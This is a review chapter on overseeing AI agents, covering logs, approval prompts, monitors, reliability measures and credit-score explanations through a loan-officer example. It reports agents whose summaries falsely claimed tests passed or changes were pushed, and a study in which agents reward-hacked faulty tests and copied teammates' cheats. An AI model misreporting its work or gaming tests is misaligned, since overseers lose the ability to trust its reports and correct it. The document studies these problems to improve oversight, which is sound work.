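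Logging is better documented. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces and 23 did so in part. But it notes that a record of an action does not show who authorised it, whether anyone checked the result, or what happens if someone disputes it. The income reader's log would need to link each corrected figure to the officer who approved it and the document that justified it.

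A standard format would make such logs easier to compare across suppliers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, were able to compare several coding agents by sorting every action into six types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They had to reject another public collection of logs because it recorded on-screen actions but none of the agent's own text, which is needed to compare what an agent reported with what it did.

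#### Summaries

Their study made that comparison across 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a final summary with four claims. On average, summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave some actions out, or it would be another log, but it should include the important ones.

The evidence for a claim was often missing. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed that it had only searched through the test files. Another reported sending its changes to a shared repository when it had only checked their status. These examples come from a sample of claims that were hard to match to the log, so they do not show how common the problem is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of the work. Readers therefore need the log most when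 an agent has departed far from its plan.

An income reader could fail in the same way. Suppose it reports checking twelve months of deposits but left out two months in which the applicant earned nothing. The summary might be accurate about every month it mentions and still give the officer the wrong income.

#### Approval prompts and logs

Approval prompts show a person one action at a time. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so respondents may be less careful than they say. According to a figure Salerno and colleagues cite, users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of prompts.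 That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless.

In the same survey, 74% of respondents said they review the agent's changes, and 67% said they check its reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. But 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip the reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of it, while 58% wanted a lasting record or audit log. A system can keep that log for later investigation and use a much shorter display to show what needs attention now.

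#### Displays that follow the software

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check an agent that operates a web browser. Participants found the agent's running log of its steps wordy and repetitive, and they missed small errors with large effects. In one session, the log listed three items as added to a restaurant order when the basket held only two, and the participant believed the log. In another task, the agent had to compare an aquarium's annual passes with day tickets for a family. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated one, and only half of those participants noticed.

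The researchers then tried other displays on 12 people. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several people who accepted wrong answers said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between displays and the sample was small, but the result is consistent with a broader criticism. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that designers build these displays around the agent's processing and neglect what the user needs. Holder and colleagues describe a similar habit among developers, who judge a system by convenient technical scores that may have little to do with the work.

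If the income reader's display were organized around the task, it would show the income figure, the months it covered, and the assumption that overtime will continue. The officer could challenge that assumption without knowing anything about the tools the software uses. A display organized around the software might instead list the files it had opened and the tools it had called.

In a final study with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements and assumptions with easier access to the agent's steps. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Of the 14 users of *Atlas* (2026), another display for long agent runs, 13 reported a lower workload, though the display took some learning. A lower workload is weak evidence of better oversight, because people can also lower their workload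 by checking less.

#### Using AI to pick out the important steps

A second AI system, or monitor, can also read the whole record and point to the decisions that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test of this from software projects. In one part, they changed what a program did but left its existing tests intact. For instance, they made a program count answers with a similar meaning as correct when the specification demanded an exact match. In another part, the monitor had to find decisions in real sessions that users later objected to, such as a clean-up step that risked deleting saved data.

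Grouping the evidence by behaviour and linking it to its source helped most of the eight models, but on the real sessions no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. Newer, stronger models may do better. For now, a bank that showed its officers only the steps a monitor selected would risk hiding important ones, so it would need to keep the full log and sample from it.

### When the system observes the person

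Observability also includes what the system can detect about the person. If the reader detects that an officer has not opened a flagged scan, it can hold the application back or repeat the warning. Holder and colleagues call this two-way observability "bi-directional transparency" and suggest that body-worn sensors might help a system recognise a person's state and limits. They note that researchers have studied the system's view of the person much less than the person's view of the system.

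Some proposed systems learn from a user's past approvals which actions to allow without asking. Salerno and colleagues object that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a real preference. An officer who clicked through fifty warnings while tired or rushed would then have taught the system to stop showing them.

Sensors do not clearly solve this. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze, heart signals, breathing, keystrokes and cursor movements. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish people who resolved a hidden defect from those who missed it. Some gaze measures did at first, but the differences faded or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. Simpler measures worked better. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.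 When they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An employer who saw only the keyboard log might have mistaken this careful work for idleness.

The volunteers consented to this monitoring for one paid experiment, but a loan officer who must accept it every day to keep a job has much less freedom to refuse. Heart and gaze records can reveal details of health and mood unrelated to checking payslips, and a manager could use them to rank or discipline staff. There is so little evidence that these signals show whether someone is really checking that collecting them for that purpose is hard to justify.

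Planted errors are less intrusive, because the bank records only whether officers catch a misread payslip, and it can report the results for a whole team. They may also sharpen attention, though perhaps only briefly. In the coding study, participants who had just encountered an obvious failure resolved 12 of the next 24 hidden defects, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

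## Predictability: behaving so that others can plan

A loan officer cannot check every figure that the AI reader takes from an applicant's payslips, however good the display. The officer has to decide beforehand which figures to leave to it, and this works only if the AI behaves regularly enough to plan around. At least four kinds of regularity matter, and a system can have one without the others.

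| Kind | Question about the income reader | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it read the same scan correctly every time? | Share of cases in which all of several tries are right |
| Robustness | Does it still read the figure correctly if the photograph is tilted? | Accuracy on altered cases divided by accuracy on the originals |
| Calibration | Is it right about 80% of the figures to which it gives 80% confidence? | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
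| Anticipation | Can the officer tell which payslips it will misread? | Gap between the team's results and those of an ideal partner who knows when to overrule it |

### Consistency and robustness

Suppose a system answers the same question $n$ times and is right $c$ times. The chance that $k$ of those tries, picked at random, are all right is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

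If the reader gets a payslip right on five of six tries, its accuracy on that payslip is 83%, but the chance that four tries picked at random from those six are all correct is 5 in 15, or 33%.

This measure treats steady failure and erratic failure as equally bad, although an officer can plan around a reader that always fails on handwritten payslips. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore score consistency separately from accuracy:

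$$\text{consistency} = \text{average of } (2p - 1)^2 \text{ over all tasks}$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

One measure of robustness is an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the original wording. This ratio can miss changes on individual tasks, because it is still 1 if rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail. A stricter test requires the agent to succeed on every version of a task.

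In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied that stricter test to current models. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, which vary the wording or the picture but keep the task the same. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated the chance that 16 tries, four at each version in a family, would all be right. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but averaged 86% when all 16 had to be right. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and 29.4 points on the stricter test.

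On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were mostly on questions it got wrong every time. It got 97.8% of single tries right, and its chance of getting the same question right on all of four tries was 97.5%. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families ($0.978^{16}$), but it passed 92.4%.

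The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They also do not show that models are less consistent than people, because the people tested answered each question only once. These people tried the original question in each family without a calculator or other tools and got 90.8% right, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

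Agents that carry out longer tasks have improved less. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. They ran each task five times, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved much more. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes them harder to audit. They coped well when the researchers made their tools fail, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The evidence is narrow. The study included only 26 airline tasks, and the newest models that Kelly and colleagues tested came out too late to be included.

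### Confidence that helps an officer choose

To measure calibration, researchers sort a system's answers into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence, $\bar{c}_b$, with the share of its answers that are right, $\bar{y}_b$:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total.

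A reader can score perfectly on this measure without helping an officer find its errors. Suppose two readers each get 90 of 100 payslip figures right. Reader A gives every figure a confidence of 90%. Reader B gives 80 figures a confidence of 100%, and all of them are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 50%, and half of them are right. Both readers are perfectly calibrated. The officer can catch all ten of reader B's errors by checking the 20 figures with 50% confidence, but reader A's scores don't show which figures to check.

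Reader A lacks discrimination. One way to measure this is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence. That happens in eight pairs out of nine for reader B and in none for reader A. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues use, it is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Reader A scores 0.91 and reader B 0.95, a small difference given how differently the two would affect an officer's workload.

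Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A supplier could therefore truthfully call a reader well calibrated even if it behaves much like reader A, so a lender should ask for measures of both calibration and discrimination.

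### Learning when a system fails

People can also learn from experience when to overrule a system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game in which paid workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer, and the worker could accept it or press a button that worked out the right one. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If $p$ is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when

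$$4p - 16(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, } p > 0.8$$

The workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed. As the game went on, their earnings got closer to those of an ideal player who already knew this. One worker needed about 45 rounds to learn that Marvin failed on small circles, after first suspecting only the small red ones. Workers earned more when one simple rule described Marvin's failures than when describing them took two rules. They did worse when the failures followed the rule only some of the time, and generally when the objects had more features to track.

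The experiment probably overstates how well people learn. Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones. Workers also saw the result after every round, whereas a loan officer may never find out that a payslip figure was wrong.

The failures of current models do not seem to follow rules as simple as "small circles". In the study by Kelly and colleagues, when one of the 12 best models failed any of the four versions in a question family, it usually failed only one. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and there were almost no failures on the other three. Those failures were consistent, but a person who had watched a model answer the other three versions would have had no reason to expect it to fail the fourth.

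People's sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to when a model will fail. Across 19 types of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest tasks. An officer who went by intuition might recheck the reader's tax arithmetic but accept a clearly printed figure that it had misread. If officers cannot learn a rule for when the reader fails, they depend more on its confidence scores, which are least useful when discrimination is poor.

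### When an update breaks a habit

An officer who has learned where a system fails may have to learn again after an update, even if the new version is more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure this problem. The compatibility of an update is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}$$

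Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the new one is right on 90 but wrong on 10 of those 80. The new model keeps 70 of the old model's 80 correct answers, so compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. Its other 20 correct answers are on the cases the old model got wrong, so all 10 of its errors are on cases where users had learned to rely on the system.

Under the Marvin game's payment scheme, a worker who knew exactly where the old model failed would accept 80 right recommendations, press the button for the other 20 cases, and earn $3.20. If the worker kept the same habits after the update, 70 of the accepted recommendations would be right and 10 wrong, and earnings would fall to $1.20. After learning the new pattern, the worker would earn $3.60. With an equally accurate but fully compatible update, the worker would still earn $3.20 at first and could then learn to earn $3.60.

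Bansal and colleagues found that the usual training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed penalising new errors more heavily during retraining, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how teams of people and machine-learning systems can perform substantially worse after an update, then recover as users adjust. It argues that recovery may take longer if users cannot see what changed, and that some users may defer to the new version just because it is newer.

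Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, where a negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The ten flips in the example are 12.5% of the old model's right answers but 10% of all cases, so a buyer comparing flip rates has to check which total each one uses. *MUSCLE* (2024) points out that counting flips misses some changes, because both versions can be wrong in different ways. If the old reader always counted overtime as basic pay and the new one counts it as a bonus, an officer's usual correction no longer works, but the number of flips stays the same.

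Language model updates still cause flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query. It found that newer versions misjudged some cases that older ones had judged correctly, and called the assumption that a new version can simply replace an old one "fundamentally flawed". Smaller updates within a generation could be more stable, though this depended on the prompt. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for ways to predict the flips in six updates of openly available models. The old model's low confidence explained only some of them, and no single signal worked best for every kind of task. A lender therefore can't count on knowing in advance which cases a new version will start getting wrong. But it can keep a set of past payslips with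 known answers, run both versions on them, and show officers the kinds of payslip where the new one does worse.

Stating requirements in the prompt also seems to help. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of two older model families and found that performance fell in 22.9% of cases after an update. Large falls were almost twice as likely for unstated requirements as for stated ones. After one minor update, for example, a model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. If the bank wants the reader to list the months it could not verify, it should put that in the instructions, even if the current version does it unprompted.

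### Predictable and legible action

When a partner acts over time, as a robot or an agent does, people have to anticipate its next moves as well as its errors. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out quickly. Predictable motion maximises $P(\text{path} \mid \text{goal})$, and legible motion maximises $P(\text{goal} \mid \text{path so far})$.

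Their model assumes that people expect efficient movement. Each path $\xi$ has a cost $C[\xi]$, such as its length, and its probability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto e^{-C[\xi]}$$

The most predictable path to a goal $G$ is therefore the cheapest one. To infer the goal, the observer asks how efficient the movement so far would be for each possible goal. If the hand started at $S$ and has reached $Q$, then

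$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\,P(G)$$

where $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and could be reaching for a cup at (3, 4) or a bowl at (−3, 4), each 5 units away. An observer initially considers both goals equally likely and judges how probable a path is by its length alone. The robot wants the cup. If it moves straight towards the cup, then after one unit the hand is 4 units from the cup and about 4.8 from the bowl, and the observer should be about 69% sure that the goal is the cup. If it first moves one unit directly to the right, the distances are about 4.5 and 5.7, and the observer should be about 77% sure. The detour is more legible because it makes the goal clearer early on, but it is less predictable because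 the whole trip is about 5.5 units long instead of 5, which makes the path only about 0.62 times as probable as the direct one.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested the model on 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot or a person reaching for one of two objects. People correctly identified the goal sooner when the motion was more legible, but the effect was small. The paths the model rated as more predictable matched people's expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to move, they got five different answers. One person thought its hand was too big to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

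In a further experiment, larger detours made the robot's goal clearer only up to a point. Beyond it, people became less confident and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a legible path may depart from the expected one.

The same choice arises for software. If an officer asks an agent to tidy an applicant's file, the agent might merge duplicate documents or delete old ones, and opening the oldest document would be a sensible first step for either. Listing the duplicates first would take slightly longer, but the officer could see that the agent was about to merge them and stop it if that was wrong. If the officer had already specified whether to merge or delete, the usual order of steps would be easier to follow. The experiments tested only movement, so applying their findings to software is an extrapolation.

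### Alone and in groups

A system may behave consistently in tests but differently at work, because it receives different inputs there. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that came with a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An agent could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat, against instructions, by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

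In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, and team agents cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

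Seeing a teammate's cheat had a larger effect. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better when the record did not already show the cheat as accepted. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2.

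Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Anyone who knew what was in the record could have predicted the cheating agents' behaviour fairly well, but a test of one agent working alone would have given the wrong prediction. A bank whose income reader can see earlier files should therefore test it with those files in view, including some in which another system skipped the bank statements and the application still went through. It is unknown whether an income reader would copy such a shortcut, because Vaid studied only programming problems with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also spread between neighbours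 in networks of 256 agents, a problem that no team can manage alone.

### Adapting without surprising people

A partner can also be too regular. If the reader always averages the last three months of pay, it is easy to predict but gives the wrong income for someone who works only in summer. A good colleague would ask for a full year's payslips. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that good long-term cooperation between people and machines requires "responsivity" as well as predictability and reliability. Responsivity is the ability to anticipate what a situation requires and respond usefully. A fast answer, for instance, is unhelpful if it interrupts someone at the wrong moment. They propose five criteria, including noticing when a person has missed a signal and putting shared goals first, but they are still turning these into a test.

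Lou and colleagues are more worried about adaptation, because an update, new instructions, extra tools or stored information about the user may change the "same" agent's policy from one day to the next. People who work together usually understand each other better with practice, but Lou and colleagues suggest that practice with such an agent could drive expectations further apart. This is an argument, not an experimental result, though the research on updates gives it some support.

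It would be better to let some parts of the system adapt and keep others fixed than to freeze all of it, because employers change their payslips and a frozen reader would start to fail on the new ones. The reader could learn each employer's layout from officers' corrections, while the rule for when it stops for an officer's input stays the same until the bank announces a change. It could also request a full year's payslips whenever pay varies by more than a set amount. The officer would not know in advance which applicants this would affect, but would know the reason for each request and what to expect next.

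How much variation is acceptable also depends on who checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act without review. In their example, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. They also accept that taking the same steps every time matters more for work that someone will audit than for open-ended creative work. The bank could let the reader try different ways of matching pay to deposits where an officer reviews each match, but require a fixed procedure where the income total goes straight into a lending decision.

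## Explainability: giving reasons people can use

A loan officer may see that a model scored an application at 480, and may have predicted that it would recommend refusal, but still be unable to tell the applicant why. A reason links the score to something else, such as a missed payment. The applicant can then check whether the missed payment happened, and the officer can judge whether it should count.

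### Disclosing and clarifying

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, distinguish transparency from explainability. A system is transparent if it discloses things such as its goals, knowledge and decisions, which answers "what" questions. It is explainable if it also clarifies how these relate and what caused them, which answers "how" and "why" questions. In their example, a robot is searching a collapsed house with a human partner. The robot discloses a decision if it says they should search the kitchen, and clarifies that decision if it adds that its sensors show two trapped people there.

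The framework's other dimension is what the person knows as a result. Designers can build disclosure and clarification into a system, but they have to measure whether people understand it.

| What the system does | What the person can do | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses nothing | Nothing (the system is incomprehensible) | "Application processed" |
| Discloses | Draw their own conclusions (interpretable) | "Score 480, pass mark 550, recommendation: refuse" |
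| Discloses and clarifies | Know how the facts and the decision relate (understandable) | "Low income and a missed payment took 120 points off the score" |

"Interpretable" describes the user's knowledge here, not a property of the model.

Researchers disagree about what counts as display and what counts as explanation. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) defines three levels of explanation that closely resemble the transparency levels for displays, except that the third also covers what would have to be different to produce another outcome. Verhagen and colleagues count the first level, what the system did, as transparency. This is mostly a dispute about words, but the addition to the third level matters to a refused applicant, who would not get it from an ordinary status display.

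Verhagen and colleagues also expect explanations to make a system easier to contest. A partner who knows why the robot chose the kitchen can object that a baby is trapped in the basement. Verhagen and colleagues left such claims for later experiments to test. Verhagen reports from simulations in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) that the effects of disclosing and clarifying depend on how much the person and the agent need each other.

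### What different people ask

*Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) advises banks to list who is involved with a model and what they need before choosing an explanation method. The table adapts this advice to the loan example.

| Who asks | Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and what would change its answer? | A few main reasons and a change that would be enough |
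| Loan officer | Which facts drove this score, and do they fit what I know about the applicant? | The contribution of each fact to this score |
| Developer | Does the model rely on something it should not? | The importance of each fact across many applications |
| Auditor | Does the model behave sensibly overall, and are the reasons given to applicants the real ones? | Overall patterns, development records and checks on a sample of reasons |

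The applicant and the officer mainly need local explanations, which concern one decision. The developer and the auditor also need global explanations, which concern the model as a whole. A developer can get one by shuffling the incomes in a set of past applications and measuring how much the model's accuracy drops. A large drop means the model relies heavily on income, but it does not explain any particular refusal. Jean and Le Pera (2025) complain in *Bridging Human Cognition and AI* that many systems give data scientists, managers, regulators and users the same explanation.

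### Dividing up a score

Suppose a bank compares applicants with a reference applicant who scores 600. Low income alone lowers the score by 40 points, and a missed payment alone lowers it by 60. Together they lower it by 120, to 480, because a missed payment counts for more in the model when income is low.

It is not obvious how much of the loss to attribute to income. Income costs 40 points if it changes first and 60 if the missed payment is already there. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over every possible order. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the points lost when the features in $S$ take the applicant's values and the others keep the reference values. The contribution of feature $i$ is

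$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are only two orders:

| Order | Cost of low income | Cost of missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income changes first | 40 | 80 |
| Missed payment comes first | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 50 | 70 |

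Income therefore contributes $(40+60)/2 = 50$ points and the missed payment $(60+80)/2 = 70$, which add up to the full 120.

A counterfactual explanation instead identifies a change that would reverse the decision. If the pass mark is 550, clearing the missed payment would do this by lifting the score from 480 to 560. Raising income to the reference level would bring the score to only 540.

An applicant could easily confuse the two kinds of answer. Someone who took 70 points to be the gain from clearing the missed payment would expect a score of 550, but the gain is 80. The gains from fixing each problem on its own are 60 and 80, which total 140. This is more than the applicant lost, because both gains include the extra 20 points lost when the two problems occur together.

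The counterfactual is useful only if the applicant can act on it. If the missed payment is a mistake in the credit file, the applicant can have it corrected. If it really happened, the bank would have to look for another change, such as a smaller loan.

### Choosing the reference applicant

Shapley contributions also depend on the reference applicant. Suppose the bank chooses one who has the same low income but no missed payment, and who scores 560. Income now contributes nothing, and the missed payment contributes all 80 points of the difference, even though the model and the application have not changed. The counterfactual advice to clear the missed payment stays the same.

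Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing refused applicants with a reference close to the pass mark, because a refusal notice should explain why the bank did not approve the application. The procedure they examine, from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrated the procedure with a reference applicant at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. An applicant compared with someone that strong might receive "low income" as a reason even if the bank approves many people with the same income.

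Choosing a good reference still leaves open how to treat combined effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to a model's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally between the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

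Ranking reasons by the gain from correcting each one would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing one, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask lenders to justify their choice of ranking rule by the purpose of the notice, rather than proposing a replacement rule.

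### When explanation methods disagree

The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature and reaches 131,072 with 17 features, so in practice lenders estimate each feature's contribution. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) names SHAP and LIME as the methods that credit researchers study most. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME fits a simple model to cases similar to the applicant's and uses that model's weights as reasons. Bücker and colleagues point out that LIME's contributions do not add up to the score.

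Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied LIME and SHAP to a model trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but only one of their top three. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Averaging the two rankings, as Pratama and Tseng's system did, produces a third ranking that matches neither method's results. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), which used German credit data instead, LIME shared only six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods.

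LIME and SHAP give different explanations partly because LIME relies on random samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. The methods also calculate different quantities, since LIME estimates a local slope for each feature and SHAP assigns each feature a share of the score. The study could not determine how much each cause contributed to the difference.

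*XALIGN* (2026) recommends treating agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to investigate. This is sensible, but agreement between several versions of SHAP is weak evidence of robustness, because they all estimate the same quantity.

Different methods can also produce the same explanation and still mislead the applicant. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a previous default ranked 16th of 17 features because the model also used a loan grade that already reflected previous defaults, and their influence was attributed to the grade. A notice based on this ranking would describe the model accurately, but it would mention the grade and omit the default behind it, which is the fact the applicant most needed to know.

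### Whether an explanation matches the model

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects a model's behaviour in a particular case. A convincing explanation can be unfaithful, such as "low income" when the model actually refused someone because of their postcode.

One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change some inputs and compare the actual change in score with the change the explanation predicts. The average squared difference between the two is called infidelity. The constructed loan score shows how much the result depends on which inputs the tester changes. The table compares the Shapley contributions with the gains from fixing each problem on its own.

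| Change | Actual gain | Prediction from Shapley contributions (50 and 70) | Prediction from single-fix gains (60 and 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Clear missed payment | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Do both | 120 | 120 | 140 |

Changing one feature at a time would show that the single-fix gains are exactly right and the Shapley contributions are off by 10 points each time, whereas changing both together would show that the Shapley contributions are exactly right and the single-fix gains are off by 20 points.

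Other tests apply to a list of reasons without numbers. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score moves when the tester removes the listed features. Sufficiency measures how well the listed features support the original result on their own. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from the others. Their four-factor example can show this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Correcting heavy credit use lowers the risk score by 4 and correcting late payments lowers it by 3, so credit use is the better single reason by comprehensiveness. But late payments alone add 3, while heavy credit use alone adds nothing, so late payments are the better reason by sufficiency.

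Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be faithful is incomplete without specifying what they should establish. If a bank explains a loan refusal by saying "You missed a payment", it could mean that it would have approved the loan had the payment been made, or that the missed payment was enough for a refusal by itself. A supplier's statement that its explanations are "faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier names the test and gives the reason for choosing it.

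### Reasons that language models write

Few applicants could use a list of contributions, so some developers have a language model turn it into sentences. Pratama and Tseng built such a system with a small model of 2.7 billion parameters. They gave the model the strongest contributions and told it not to invent anything. They checked its explanation for one applicant, who had an income of $92,000, wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and had an estimated 94% chance of default.

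The size of the loan made by far the largest contribution, but the explanation did not mention it. Instead, it attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and venture, although the calculated contributions of all three lowered the risk. The text was fluent enough that a casual reviewer could have missed these errors. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the model relied on common assumptions about credit, such as that ventures are risky. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and larger current models may do better.

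Pratama and Tseng recommend checking each text automatically before anyone reads it. The software would confirm that the text names only features from the list, gets the direction of each one right, and includes the most important. If a text fails, the bank would send a fixed template instead. The check only compares the text with the contributions, which could still be unfaithful to the scoring model.

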